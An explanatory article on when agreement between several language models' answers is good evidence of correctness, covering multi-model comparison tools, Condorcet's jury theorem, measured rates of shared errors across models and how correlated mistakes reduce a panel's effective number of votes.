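# When comparing answers from several language models justifies confidence

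## What people infer from answers placed side by side

In a side-by-side comparison, two or more AI language models get the same prompt and a reader judges their answers against each other. People do this to check a fact, pick the best of several drafts, or decide which model to use. The compared models form a panel, whether the reader opens them one by one or a product runs them all at once. The practice is common among technical users. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers from social media, nearly all of them AI specialists or other technical practitioners. Of these, 82% had informally tested models on their own prompts, and reading outputs side by side was among the most common methods. Less specialised users do something similar when they doubt an answer. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people who searched for information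 with a chatbot, some participants checked an answer they doubted against another AI and others against the web.

*Can you trust AI?*, a test of AI tools published by the British consumer organisation Which? in November 2025, included the question "How should I invest my £25k annual ISA allowance?" The question contains a deliberate error, because the yearly limit for ISAs, which are tax-free savings accounts, is £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the error and advised on investing the full £25,000, which could lead a saver to break the tax authority's rules. Gemini, Meta's assistant and Perplexity corrected the figure.

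Suppose a saver puts the question to three of these five tools. Of the ten possible trios, one gives three answers that correct the limit, six give two, and three give only one because they include both ChatGPT and Copilot. The saver cannot tell which kind of trio they have picked.

### Four conclusions and the evidence each would need

A reader who sees several models' answers side by side may conclude that an answer is right because the models agree, that something is wrong because they differ, that one answer is the best, or that one model is the best. People easily move from one of these conclusions to another, although each needs its own evidence.

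The most natural inference is that an answer is more likely to be right when models agree on it. Office Watch's *Microsoft Copilot Researcher Gets a Two-Brain Upgrade*, a guide for users of Microsoft's software, describes a finding that two models reach independently as a stronger signal than a finding from one. It may well be stronger, but how much stronger depends on how often the two models make the same mistake. To rely on agreement, the saver would need to know how often these models had been right when they agreed on questions of this kind. In the Which? test, according to National Technology News' *Which? research finds AI tools giving ‘inaccurate and risky advice’*, ChatGPT, Meta and Google's AI Overview all misunderstood a question about slow broadband in the same way, so comparing those three would not have exposed the mistake. All three overlooked that some providers have not signed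 the voluntary code that lets customers leave a contract without penalty.

Agreement also sways people strongly, whether or not it is good evidence. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked 348 people in an online experiment to make yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants gave a first answer, read advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and then answered again. On the income task with three advisers, people whose first answer went against the majority switched 84% of the time when the panel was unanimous and 44% of the time when it split two to one. Participants who started out right and faced a wrong majority kept their answer 21% of the time when the panel was unanimous and 60% of the time when it split. The advisers were simple statistical models, each 70% accurate, with explanations written by GPT-4o, so the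 experiment measures how people respond to agreement, not how often language models agree on an error.

Disagreement seems a safer guide than agreement. If one answer puts the ISA limit at £20,000 and another treats it as £25,000, at least one of them is wrong, and the reader needs no further evidence to know that. Most differences between long answers aren't contradictions of this kind. One may recommend shares and another cash, and both may be defensible for different savers. The reader can infer an error only where the answers contradict each other on a point that has one right answer. The reader should also ask whether a single model, asked repeatedly, would have varied as much. People do take variation as a bad sign. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants whose confidence had fallen cited seeing ChatGPT change its answer as one reason.

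Readers apply several standards at once when they choose the best answer. When Itzhak and colleagues asked their respondents how they judged outputs, 92% chose correctness, 59% clarity and 41% fit with their own work. Correctness is the hardest of these to judge from the text alone. A saver could easily prefer a tidy plan for £25,000 to an answer that opens by objecting to the question. If the saver chooses without checking against an established answer, the choice is a preference vote. It is good evidence of what the reader likes, but somebody has to look up the limit to show that the preferred answer is correct.

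The broadest conclusion people draw is that one model is best, because it also covers questions nobody has asked yet. Meta's assistant corrected the ISA limit but got the broadband question wrong, so a saver who chose it because of the first answer would have been disappointed by the second. Judging which model is best requires a stated criterion and many prompts drawn from the work the model will do. Websites such as Arena, where visitors vote between two unnamed models, collect many comparisons, but they measure preference.

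Comparing models on a set of prompts, even a large one, supports conclusions only about similar prompts and readers. Itzhak and colleagues took 200 programming problems, had a model rewrite them to suit four imagined users, and then had language models acting as judges pick the better of two responses from each user's point of view. They measured the win rate, the share of comparisons in which one model's answer beats the other's. For the imagined beginner, the win rate between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o was 0.09 on the original problems and 0.94 on the personalised ones. When the problems were reworded without being personalised, it was 0.08. No real beginners took part, but a reversal this large is a reason to distrust any ranking published without a description of whose prompts were used.

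### Why one model can give two answers

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software then usually draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. The model computes the next scores from the text so far, including the new token, so a small early difference can change the rest of the answer, as Hydari and Iqbal explain in *The Token Not Taken* (2026). In the savings example, one run might begin by dividing up the £25,000 and another by noting the limit, and the rest of each answer would follow from its opening.

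A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. Even at zero, where the software always takes the most probable token, the same request often produces different answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why. Computers round numbers as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. Working from left to right, 10²⁰ + 0.1 − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ + 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds. This shifts the tokens' scores very slightly, and occasionally a different token becomes the most probable. *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* reports Thinking Machines' test on a large Qwen model, in which 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different outputs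 that all matched for the first 102 tokens.

Answers to a repeated question can also differ for reasons other than arithmetic. Hydari and Iqbal list changes of model version, web pages that have changed since the last search, and stored memory or retrieved documents that enter the prompt without the user typing them. When any of these differ, the model or its input has changed, even if the user typed the same question.

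A difference between two models is naturally judged against self-consistency, or how often one model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. Self-consistency can be close to the agreement between models from competing companies. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026), which scored agreement beyond a baseline, GPT-5.4 scored 0.272 with its own second answer and 0.203 with Claude Opus 5, a competitor's model. Two different human readers scored 0.040. Much of the apparent difference between the two models would therefore have appeared if one of them had answered twice.

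### What counts as the same answer, and as a right one

The answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, so it is trivial to check whether two answers match and whether either is correct. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) points this out in explaining its choice of test. This ease of checking is why so much of the research on agreement uses such questions. But people mostly ask for answers in sentences, and then somebody has to decide what counts as a match. Magic Numbers' *AI Model Groupthink* (2026) describes a tool that asks 12 models for their top three of anything and counts the votes. Asked for the best castles in Ireland, one model may name "Rock of Cashel" and another "Cashel Rock", so the tool uses a further model to identify these as the same place. Longer answers are harder to compare. Two replies to the savings question might recommend different investments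 while both accept the false £25,000 limit, and a summary of their differences could easily miss the shared mistake.

Judging whether an answer is correct requires a reference answer, one established as correct independently of the models being compared. For the ISA question, it is the official limit. The feature in Google Cloud's *Compare prompts* can set a response beside a "ground truth" as well as beside another response. Many questions have no reference answer, and models may agree on them just as firmly. ModelCompare's *Every AI model has the same "controversial" take on humans* (2026) asked 12 models three times each for their most controversial opinion of people, and 29 of 35 answers made the same point, that humans put belonging ahead of truth. The castle-ranking tool also has no reference answer. Magic Numbers scored DeepSeek's model highest for agreement with the other eleven,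 at 0.59, and Claude Haiku lowest, at 0.32, and cautioned that more consensus is not necessarily better.

Answers from several models can count as separate votes only if each model answered without seeing the others' answers. If the saver pastes ChatGPT's plan into Gemini and asks whether it is sound, Gemini may agree partly because it was shown that plan. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) tested four models on 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three datasets. The models first received only the question and its context, and then the same question with a summary of answers attributed to friends, experts or other language models. This design makes it possible to count how often a model's answer moves toward the one it was shown. Even models that answer separately may share errors that come from similar training.

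### The tools people use in 2026

The simplest method is still to open several browser tabs and paste the same prompt into each. This needs no setup and keeps each model's answer out of the others' prompts, but the tabs may differ in more than the model. Ask Sage's *Side-by-Side Evaluation*, the manual for one commercial tool, warns that settings drift between separate chats, so users end up comparing configurations rather than models. That matters for claims about the underlying models, but it may not matter to someone choosing between finished products, since the configuration is part of what they will use.

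Split-screen tools send one prompt to several models and show the replies side by side. Dartmouth College offers one to its members, and its *How can I compare the results of two different models?* explains that users can also add several instances of the same model. This is useful because it shows how much one model's answers vary before the reader attributes a difference to the choice of model. Google has a version for developers that compares its own Gemini and Gemma models. Kampf (2024), in *Compare Mode in Google AI Studio*, presented it as a way to weigh response quality against speed and cost.

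A newer kind of product also does some of the comparing for the user. Perplexity, an AI search company, launched Model Council on 5 February 2026 for its Max subscribers on the web. According to Mishra, in *Perplexity Rolls Out Model Council to Compare AI Answers and Improve Trust*, it sends one question to three models, which answer separately, and marks where they agree and where they differ. Users are meant to be more confident where the models agree and to look more closely where they differ. CIOL's *Perplexity's Model Council aims to fix the model choice problem* gives Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.0 as examples of the models at launch. It adds that a separate model, the synthesiser, reads their answers, resolves conflicts where it can and writes a single reply. Anyone reading that reply therefore relies on the synthesiser's judgement as well as on the other three models.

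Microsoft followed within two months, announcing two features for its research assistant in a Copilot blog post, *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026). In Council, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model each write a complete report, and a judge model then summarises where they agree, where they diverge and what each contributes alone. In Critique, one model drafts a report and a second reviews and improves it, so the user gets one revised report and no independent second report. Microsoft reports that Critique scored 7 points higher on a benchmark of 100 research tasks than the best system in the benchmark's original paper, but it gives no such figures for Council. It nevertheless tells users that Council lets them choose between reports "with higher confidence", and restricts the feature to customers in its early-access programme.

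The mobile app OneAnswerAI turns the first of the four conclusions into a rule. Foroudian's *OneAnswerAI compares AI models for answers* describes a layer that compares replies from OpenAI, Gemini and Claude and accepts only information "supported by consensus". Applied to the answers from ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini on the savings question, the same rule could have discarded the one correction the saver needed.

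Comparing answers is still worthwhile. A saver who asked only ChatGPT about the £25,000 would have had no sign of a problem. If they had then picked one of the other four tools in the Which? test at random, they would have had a three in four chance of seeing the correct limit, which they could have confirmed on a government website. Duke University's *Using an AI Council to Improve Reasoning, Verification and Decision Making* (2026) rightly says that a council of AI perspectives improves the process around an answer, by checking assumptions and exposing uncertainty, but cannot guarantee that the answer is true. The study by Tsuchiya and Baba gives some support for a modest gain. People who saw three advisers got about 74% of the income predictions right, against 71% for people who saw one. Three advisers also helped on a task about speed dating, though not measurably on one about reoffending.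 Five advisers brought no further improvement on any of the tasks.

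## When agreement is evidence that an answer is correct

Suppose three models answer the same multiple-choice question separately and all choose B. B is probably correct if each model is usually right on questions of this kind, the models err independently, and their wrong answers are spread across the options. Independence means that a mistake by one model does not make a mistake by another more likely. The spread of wrong answers means that two models that are both wrong will often choose different options. Under these conditions, three matching answers are far more likely to come from three correct models than from three that made the same mistake.

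Testing each model alone shows how often it is right, but not whether its errors are independent of the others'. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the example of two models that judge whether claims are true. The first wrongly accepts 10% of false claims and the second 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time. If the first accepts every false claim that the second accepts, the figure rises to 5%, even though each model's accuracy is unchanged.

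How much wrong answers scatter depends partly on the form of the question. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that two models picking wrong options at random on a four-option question will match one time in three. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers always match because there is only one way to be wrong.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematics behind this argument comes from the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet, who worked out in 1785 when a majority is more reliable than a single voter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the theorem two conditions: every voter has the same probability of being right, which is above one half, and whether one voter is right is statistically independent of whether the others are. If an odd number of such voters choose between two options, the probability that the majority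 is right rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty.

If three voters are each right 80% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.8³, or 51.2%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 38.4%. The majority is right 89.6% of the time. With nine voters, the figure is 98%. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, calculate that 100,000 voters who are each right 51% of the time would almost never produce a wrong majority. They treat this as a sign that something is wrong with the conditions, since real electorates are not infallible.

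With more than two options, voters don't need to be right even half the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an extension by List and Goodin in which each voter only has to be more likely to choose the correct answer than any particular wrong one. Suppose three models are each right on 40% of questions and spread their errors evenly over three wrong options. Their unanimous answers are then right about 73% of the time. If all their errors go to one tempting option instead, the figure is 23%, and adding more models lowers it further. This would explain why, in earlier work cited by *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026), taking the majority of one model's repeated answers can lower accuracy on hard questions.

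Independence is the condition that fails most often, and it can fail even when the voters never communicate. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government that asks a group of economists, late in 2007, whether a recession is coming. The economists never speak to one another, but they read the same published figures. If those figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most of the economists will be wrong together. Shared information can mislead separate models too. In the consumer test of AI tools described earlier, the £25,000 figure in the savings question was a common influence on the tools, and ChatGPT and Copilot both accepted it.

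Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore treat voters as independent only once the problem is fixed. Each voter is more likely to be right than wrong on an easy problem, and more likely to be wrong than right on a misleading one. As the group grows, its majority becomes almost certain to be right about easy problems and wrong about misleading ones. Its overall accuracy approaches the share of problems that are easy, so if four in five are easy, the limit is 80%. A larger group can do worse than one person. In one of their examples, voters are right 99% of the time on half the problems and 49% of the time on the rest. A single voter is then right 74% of the time, while the majority of a very large group is right only about half the time.

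### How far to trust a unanimous answer

Condorcet's theorem gives the majority's accuracy over all questions, but someone judging a unanimous answer needs to know how often unanimous answers are right.

Suppose three models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options. Each model then picks any given wrong option 6.7% of the time. All three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of questions, and all three choose the same wrong option on 3 × 0.067³ = 0.09%. Their unanimous answers are therefore right 51.2 / 51.29 = 99.8% of the time.

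Now suppose 10% of the questions are misleading, and every model makes the same mistake on them. To keep each model's overall accuracy at 80%, its accuracy on the other 90% of questions must rise to 0.8 ÷ 0.9, or 88.9%. All three models are then right on 0.9 × 0.889³ = 63.2% of questions and all make the same mistake on 10%. The share of unanimous answers that are right falls to 86%, although each model is as accurate as before.

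| | Three models, independent errors | Three models, 10% misleading questions | Nine models, 10% misleading questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All right (share of questions) | 51.2% | 63.2% | 31.2% |
| All misled (share of questions) | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Same wrong answer by coincidence (share of questions) | 0.09% | 0.01% | almost 0% |
| Unanimous answers that are right | 99.8% | 86.3% | 75.7% |

Unanimity among nine models is weaker evidence than unanimity among three. On an ordinary question, one mistake by any of the nine breaks the agreement, so the models are unanimous and right on only 31.2% of questions. On every misleading question, all nine still give the same wrong answer. With 19 models or more, a unanimous answer would be wrong more often than right. The majority vote nevertheless becomes more accurate as the panel grows, from 87% with three models to 90% with nine. With three models,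 an answer that wins by two votes to one is right 96% of the time, more often than a unanimous one, because a misleading question never splits the panel.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn et al., 2016) applies the same reasoning to police line-ups. It allows for the possibility that a line-up is so biased that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty. A long run of witnesses picking the same person then starts to point to a biased line-up. According to *Overwhelming evidence?* (2016), an account of the work from the University of Adelaide, the case against the suspect is strong after three identifications and weakens with each further one. It adds that unanimity would not be surprising if the suspect had held the witnesses hostage for a month, because they would all know the face well. Similarly, there is no reason to be suspicious when a panel of models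 agrees on an easy question, such as the capital of France.

According to a post on Columbia University's statistics blog, also titled *Too good to be true*, the paper contains no data on actual line-ups and its conclusion probably depends on an assumption of independence. The same objection applies to the worked example, in which the 10% figure is invented. Many real questions mislead some models but not others, so they can't simply be divided into ordinary and misleading ones, and real models also differ in accuracy. Only measurements can show how much to trust unanimous answers in practice.

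### Liu's test of agreement between four models

In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) used a panel of four models from different developers: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Each model answered every problem once without seeing the others' work. The problems came from seven standard benchmarks. Five are mathematical: GSM8K (primary-school problems), MATH-500, OlympiadBench and the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American competition. The others are GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects and offers ten options per question.

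In the main experiment, Qwen produced 12 candidate solutions to each problem. Two methods then chose from these same candidates, so neither had better ones to choose from. Repeated sampling took the answer that Qwen gave most often. Panel agreement took the candidate that matched the most answers from the other three models. The last column below gives the share of problems with at least one correct candidate, which is the highest score any method could get.

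| Benchmark | Problems | Repeated sampling | Panel agreement | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 96.7% | 97.2% | 97.9% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 95.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 674 | 65.4% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| AIME-2024 | 30 | 36.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| AIME-2025 | 30 | 33.3% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| GPQA | 198 | 33.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 1,000 | 43.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% |

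Panel agreement scored higher than repeated sampling on every benchmark. Its 20-point lead on AIME-2024 comes from six problems that only panel agreement got right, and there were none that only repeated sampling got right. If the methods were equally good, all six would favor panel agreement by chance one time in 64, so the advantage is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The seven-point lead on OlympiadBench comes from far more problems. The lead on GPQA is not statistically significant.

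Sampling Qwen more often did not make it as accurate as the four models together. With 32 samples, its most common answer was right on 43.3% of the AIME-2024 problems. When the four models voted with one answer each, without being restricted to Qwen's candidates, they got 70% right.

Some of this advantage may come from better voters rather than independent errors. DeepSeek's own most common answer was right on 63.3% of the AIME-2024 problems, so Qwen would gain from DeepSeek's vote even if the two often erred together. Liu repeated the experiment with DeepSeek supplying the candidates, and panel agreement was still more accurate, at 83.3% compared with 63.3%. It was also more accurate on GPQA, at 35.4% compared with 28.8%, and this time the difference was significant.

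A fairer test of independence compared panels of different models with panels made by sampling one model repeatedly. The single-model results were averaged over the four models, so the voters were equally accurate on average in both cases. Mixed panels did 12.5 to 16.7 points better on AIME-2024, but between 0.8 points worse and 3.6 points better on AIME-2025 and GPQA. The evidence that independence itself adds accuracy therefore comes mostly from AIME-2024, which has 30 problems.

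### A formula for unanimous mistakes

Liu also derived a formula for how often a whole panel agrees on one wrong answer. It needs the models' average accuracy, *a*; their error correlation, *ρ*; and the shared-mistake rate, *s*, which is the chance that a model that errs gives the particular wrong answer that attracts the others. For three models the formula is

*s*³ × (1 − *a*) × [(1 − *a*)*k* + 1] / (*k* + 1) × [(1 − *a*)*k* + 2] / (*k* + 2), where *k* = 1/*ρ* − 1.

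A fourth model adds another factor of *s* and another fraction, with 3 in place of 2.

The terms after *s*³ give the chance that all three models are wrong. In an example with an accuracy of 0.8, an error correlation of 0.3 and a shared-mistake rate of 0.6, *k* is 2.33 and (1 − *a*)*k* is 0.467. The first model errs with probability 0.2. If it does, the question is probably hard, and the chance that the second model errs rises to 1.467 ÷ 3.333, or 0.44. If both err, the chance for the third is 2.467 ÷ 4.333, or 0.57. Multiplying these three probabilities gives a 5.0% chance that all three err. Each then gives the attractive wrong answer with probability 0.6, so all three give it with probability 0.6³, or 0.216. They therefore agree on that wrong answer for about 1.1% of questions. With independent errors, the figure would be 0.2³ × 0.216, or 0.17%.

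Under the same assumptions, all three models are right on 61.4% of questions, so about 98% of their unanimous answers are correct, compared with 86% in the example with misleading questions. That example implies a realistic error correlation of 0.44, close to the average of 0.47 that Liu measured between models from different developers. Its percentage is lower mainly because models misled by a question always make the same mistake. If the shared-mistake rate in the formula rises from 0.6 to 1, the panel is unanimously wrong on 5.0% of questions, and only 92% of its unanimous answers are correct.

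Gorbett and colleagues use a simpler formula for two models that judge true-or-false claims, where the shared-mistake rate is always 1. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, they both accept a false claim at a rate of *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]. If both error rates are 0.2 and the correlation *ρ* is 0.3, this rate is 0.04 + 0.048, or 8.8%. Liu's formula gives the same figure for two models when *s* is 1.

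Using either formula requires questions with known answers, because accuracy and error correlation cannot be measured without them. Liu suggests that a few hundred are enough. Across the seven benchmarks, the predicted rate of unanimous mistakes differed from the measured rate by 0.9 percentage points on average. The formula was this accurate only when it allowed for several attractive wrong answers per question. With only one, it predicted 41.1% for MMLU-Pro, where the measured rate was 14.3%. The predictions also used statistics from the same answers they were predicting, so the close fit shows that the formula describes these panels well but doesn't show that it would predict the result on a new kind of question.

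### Measured rates and two doubts about them

The following figures are for the four models voting directly.

| Benchmark | Vote is right | Panel is unanimous | Unanimous answers that are right | All agree on one wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 97.3% | 93.5% | 98.5% | 1.4% |
| MATH-500 | 95.6% | 85.0% | 99.5% | 0.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 73.4% | 53.4% | 92.5% | 4.0% |
| AIME-2024 | 70.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0% |
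| AIME-2025 | 43.3% | 20.0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPQA | 36.9% | 13.1% | 76.9% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 45.8% | 48.0% | 70.2% | 14.3% |

The perfect AIME scores come from only 16 unanimous answers. A panel whose unanimous answers were wrong 17% of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of getting all 16 right. The results for MATH-500 and OlympiadBench are more reliable.

On every benchmark except AIME, answers backed by exactly three of the four models were right less often than unanimous ones. On MATH-500, they were right about 89% of the time, compared with about 99.5% for unanimous answers. On MMLU-Pro, the rates were about 33% and 70%. These results show no sign of the pattern in the worked example, where a split vote was more trustworthy than a unanimous one. Real misleading questions evidently split panels too, and agreement still helps to separate easy questions from hard ones.

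MMLU-Pro has by far the highest rate of unanimous mistakes. Having more options makes wrong answers less likely to match by chance, though Liu attributes the high rate to the test's ten options, arguing that they force wrong answers to match. Four models choosing at random among wrong options would all match one time in 27 if there were three such options, and one time in 729 if there were nine. The vote was right on 45.8% of the MMLU-Pro questions, so all four models can have been wrong on at most 54.2%. Random choice would therefore have produced a unanimous mistake on at most 0.07% of questions, and the measured rate is about 190 times that. Something other than chance must have led the models to the same wrong answers, possibly a shared misconception, an especially plausible wrong option or a fault in the grading.

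The GPQA results suggest a problem with the grading. The vote was right 36.9% of the time, which is poor on a test with four options, where guessing scores 25%. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, a member of the same panel, 48 GPQA questions with their options, and the model's most common answer was right on 63% of them.

The gap probably arose because Liu's models were not given the answer options. The prompt printed in the paper's appendix has a place for the problem but none for the options, and the GPQA answers the paper discusses are numbers and phrases, even though the paper says it graded GPQA by matching letters. In one case, all four models gave an enthalpy of 1900 kJ per mole and the answer key had 11.44 kJ per gram, which the paper describes as the same quantity in another unit. A list of options would have shown which unit to use.

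The panel was unanimous on 26 GPQA questions, and the grader marked six of those answers wrong. Liu inspected all six and concluded that two were correct answers in a different format. Counting those two as right raises the accuracy of unanimous answers from 77% to 85%.

The MMLU-Pro scores may have the same defect. Qwen's 12 attempts included a correct answer on only 48.9% of questions, whereas 12 random guesses among ten options would include it 72% of the time. The comparison is loose because a model, unlike a random guesser, tends to repeat its answer. Still, the score is strangely low for a model that gets 95% on MATH-500. If the options were missing here too, some of the 143 unanimous mistakes could be correct answers that the grader failed to recognise. Until somebody inspects those cases, the 14.3% is weak evidence about how often models share misconceptions. The mathematics results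 don't have this problem because their questions aren't multiple choice.

### Questions on which agreement means most

Agreement is strong evidence when a question has many possible wrong answers and nothing makes the models likely to choose the same one. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so models that make errors at different points in a calculation will usually arrive at different numbers. The AIME-2025 problems were hard enough that the four-model vote was right only 43% of the time, yet all six unanimous answers were correct. The vote was right about as often on MMLU-Pro (46%), but nearly a third of the unanimous answers counted as wrong. Low accuracy therefore doesn't by itself make agreement worthless, and whether the wrong answers coincide matters more.

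Ding found a similar contrast when one model answered the same question repeatedly. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course collected 265,000 answers from models in the GPT-4.1 family. The more often a model repeated its most common answer, the more likely that answer was to be correct. This link was stronger on AIME than on GPQA in all six conditions, with rank correlations of 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME and 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA, where 1 would be a perfect link. The two tests differ in subject as well as format, so the number of possible answers may not explain the whole difference.

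Models that share a bias for or against certain positions in a list of options will also sometimes choose the same answer regardless of its content. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, though the size of the drop is uncertain with so few questions. The larger GPT-4.1 fell less, from 46% to 39%. Both models chose option D only about 15% of the time, whatever it contained.

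Computer programs are close to the best case for treating agreement as evidence of correctness, because a program can be wrong in many ways and running it shows what it does. Liu had the panel write programs for 164 tasks and counted programs as agreeing if they gave identical outputs on about 25 test inputs per task. Liu then used separate tests to check whether the programs were correct. Where the whole panel agreed, 95% passed, compared with 53% where it split.

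Agreement is weaker evidence when the question is yes-or-no. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs drawn from 15 open models judge true-or-false claims. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. The question "Can I put £25,000 into ISAs this year?" has only one possible wrong answer and gives every model the same misleading figure. "What is the yearly ISA limit?" avoids both problems, so matching answers to it would be better evidence.

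Agreement is also weaker evidence when a familiar rule almost fits the question. One of the GPQA questions in Liu's study described an absorption line, a gap in the light from a distant object. All four models took it to be the best-known hydrogen line and answered on that basis, but the expected answer was the cold gas between the stars. On a question about a particle accelerator, all four set up the calculation in the same way and got 2,500 revolutions, but the answer key had 3,536. To discount the agreement, a reader would need to know enough science to recognise the shortcut.

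When a question depends on interpretation, models can agree because they interpret the material in the same way. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified what was going wrong for students in 100 items from school mathematics tutoring conversations. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the labels that two human raters had settled on through discussion. Before that discussion, the raters' agreement with each other was 0.17 to 0.19 lower than the models'. Judging quality by agreement alone would therefore have favored the models' labels over the raters', even though the models often differed from the interpretation the raters settled on.

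## How often different models make the same mistake

Models from different companies pick the same wrong answer far more often than they would by chance. The largest measurement is in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM (71 models) and one run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (349 models). For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong option. Leaving out the questions that both got right keeps two good models from looking alike merely because they are good.

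When two models both got a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM matched more often than chance. A few pairs made nearly identical mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 both missed about 22% of the HELM questions and gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of those, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

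These models date from about 2024 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced them all. Two papers from 2026 found similar results with later models. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compared three models, including GPT-5 nano, on 1,500 questions about images. Ding compared GPT-4.1, which is now also an old model, with three Claude models on 46 of the GPQA science questions. Both papers calculated the chance rate by shuffling answers among the questions. Shuffling preserves a model's tendency to favour one letter and breaks only the link between each answer and its question, so it is a stricter test than assuming that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen.

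| Source | Models | Same wrong option when both are wrong | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* | 71 models on HELM | 60% | 33% |
| *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* | 349 models on Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |
| *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* | Three models, questions about images | 64–74% | 26–27% |
| Ding | GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% (10 of 15) | 31% |
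| Ding | GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71% (10 of 14) | 38% |
| Ding | GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 | 50% (6 of 12) | 27% |

Ding's percentages rest on very few questions, and the result for Opus could be chance.

More accurate models share more of their errors. On HELM, a pair in which both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average had matching errors about 13 points more often than an average pair. Coming from the same company added only 2 points. On Hugging Face, the same accuracy difference added about 5 points, a shared company 7, and a shared base architecture 8. Goel and colleagues, working at the same time, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Choosing the most accurate models for a panel therefore also tends to select models that make the same mistakes.

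Shared errors also distort any test that uses one model's answers as the answer key. Suppose the key model is right on 80% of questions and a weaker model on 60%. Both are right on 55% and both are wrong on 15%, and when both are wrong they give the same answer 60% of the time. The weaker model then gets credit for the 55% plus another 9% on which it repeats the key's mistakes, so it scores 64%, four points too high. A model better than the key scores too low. If it is right on 90% of questions, and on 77% together with the key, it loses credit for the 13% on which it is right and the key is wrong. Even with about 4% added for shared mistakes, it scores about 81%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found on HELM that each key model overrated weaker models, especially those from its own company, and underrated stronger ones.

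### Nine models with about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measures how much information a whole panel of models provides, which pairwise matches don't show. It expresses the loss from shared mistakes as an effective number of votes, meaning how many independent voters would provide as much information as the panel. The panel had nine models from seven companies: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. All date from 2024 and 2025, and none is among today's leading models.

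Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. The reference answer was the most common label among 100 human annotators. Kohli marked each model as right or wrong on every item and calculated how strongly errors were correlated between each pair of models. The average correlation across the 36 pairs of models was 0.391, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means errors that always coincide.

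The effective number of votes follows from how averaging reduces random variation. The average of *n* independent votes has 1/*n* of the variance of a single vote. If nine votes have a correlation of *ρ* between each pair, their average has (1 + 8*ρ*)/9 of that variance. The nine are therefore worth as much as *n* independent votes when 1/*n* = (1 + 8*ρ*)/9, or

*n* = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18.

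With five models of this kind, the same calculation gives 1.95 votes, so the last four add an average of less than a quarter of a vote each. Adding more such models would never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

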